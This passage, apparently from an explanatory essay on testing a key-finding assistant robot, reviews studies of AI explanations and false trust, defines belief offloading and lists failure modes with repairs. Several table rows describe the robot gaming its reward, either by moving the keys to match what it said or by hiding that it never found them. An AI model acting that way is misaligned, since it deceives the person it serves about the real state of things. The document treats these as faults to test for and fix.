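The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides helped them tell right from wrong, although each group had only 25 people, and the gap between 54 and 47 per cent is about seven judgements. Palod and colleagues write that one-sided explanations increase false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but by that measure the group given no explanation did worst, at 47.3 per cent. Tests of Ana's robot should likewise include runs in which its sentence or photograph is wrong, to see whether she notices.

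Both experiments measured whether people accepted an answer at the time, but not whether they could still give it later without help. The results are therefore evidence about reliance, not learning.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) offers concepts for the longer term but no measurements. The paper uses the term *belief offloading* when a person adopts a belief because of what an AI system told her, reasons or acts on it, and continues to rely on it in other situations. In *delegation*, by contrast, she lets the system do the research but decides for herself what to believe. Looking up a plain fact is only *cognitive offloading*, like storing a phone number instead of remembering it.

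By these definitions, asking where the keys are is at most cognitive offloading. Ana would come closer to belief offloading if the robot told her that her flatmate was careless with her things and she began to treat him accordingly. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly aligned systems could weaken people's cognitive skills, but they too argue that this risk exists without measuring it.

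A tester can measure this worry in Ana's case by testing her without the robot. If she answers correctly only when the robot is in the room, she can get the information from it but hasn't learned it. That may be fine for someone who always has the robot with her, but it isn't what Ana asked for.

### Failures and repairs

The table lists failures that these tests can reveal and the part of the model that needs to change.

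| Failure | How it shows | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana guesses the right place | She is right once, but only about a quarter of the time over many random placements | Reward her probability for the true place with a proper score |
| The assistant always says "desk" | Her answer stays the same when the keys are elsewhere | Train the assistant on varied locations and score her belief against the real one |
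| She doesn't hear the robot | Her answers match those in the silent runs | Make hearing uncertain in the observation model |
| She trusts the robot less than it assumes | She names the right place but says she is unsure | Keep several candidate levels of trust and plan for the lowest plausible one |
| She hasn't put three empty places together | She hesitates, or searches the desk again | Base the goal on what she explicitly believes, or give the inference a probability |
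| She forgets | She is right at noon and wrong at six | Add forgetting and reward her belief until her sister arrives |
| The robot moves the keys to match its words | She is right, but the keys are no longer where they were | Forbid the robot to change their location |
| A visitor moves the keys | She is sure of the old place | Keep the current location in the reward, so that reporting the change pays |
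| She is satisfied with a false answer | Her rating is high and her answer is wrong | Replace her rating with a score against the real location |
| The robot conceals that it hasn't found the keys | She is sure of a place that the robot never checked | Reward it for admitting failure |
| She can answer only with the robot's help | She is right when it is present and wrong when it is away | Compute the reward from what she believes without its help |
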